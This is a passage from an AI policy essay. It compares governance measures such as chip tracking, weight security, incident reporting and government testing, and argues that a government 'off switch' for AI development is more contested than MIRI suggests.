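| Tracking advanced chips | Inspectors can find the chips they need to control | Officials can catch smugglers who supply China | Whether foreign inspectors may visit American data centres |
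| Protecting model weights | Theft is less likely to defeat a halt | A company keeps its lead and its trade secrets | Whether developers may publish the weights of powerful models |
| Reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers | The public learns how dangerous AI is | Legislators can avoid rules against imaginary dangers | Which incidents should trigger restrictions |
| Hiring government experts to test models | Officials know when to stop development | Officials can fix a specific problem without a wider ban | Whether the experts can block a model |
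| Talking to China about verification | The talks could lead to a treaty | An accident is less likely to become a military crisis | Whether to accept any limits |

Some supporters of these measures have opposite aims. MIRI wants capable agencies so that governments can take drastic action, while Fist and colleagues and another article in Lawfare support them partly as a way to avoid it. Fist and colleagues, who want to prepare for pacing without committing to it, fear that a backlash against AI could lead to badly reasoned laws such as broad bans on new data centres. The Lawfare article warns that without more expertise in government, the next sudden jump in capabilities could leave officials with no option but a crackdown.

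The agreement can last until someone has to use what the agencies build. Once a test shows that a model can automate much of AI research, one official will see a reason to stop, another a reason to require more safeguards, and a third a reason to hurry before China gets there. Winter and Bullock criticise the precautionary principle for offering little guidance on what to regulate, but their own programme has the same weakness, because it does not settle what would justify a restriction.

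Business Standard reports that OpenAI asked for common industry standards, so that companies that take time over safety don't fall behind those that hurry. Supporters of a halt could use this argument just as well, because a common rule would help with that problem whether it slowed everyone by a month or stopped everyone for ten years. OpenAI and Anthropic want the slower pace, and MIRI wants the stop.

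The off switch is harder to agree on than MIRI suggests. MIRI calls it uncontroversial that humanity should be able to stop AI development, and says that building the means to do so does not commit anyone to using them. But a working off switch makes a halt more attractive. In the worked example, cutting the chance of failure from 50% to 20% changed the best choice from regulation to a stop. A government that has an off switch may also use it by mistake or to punish a company it dislikes. Someone who thinks a halt would be a disaster can therefore reasonably support incident reports and better security while opposing the off switch.
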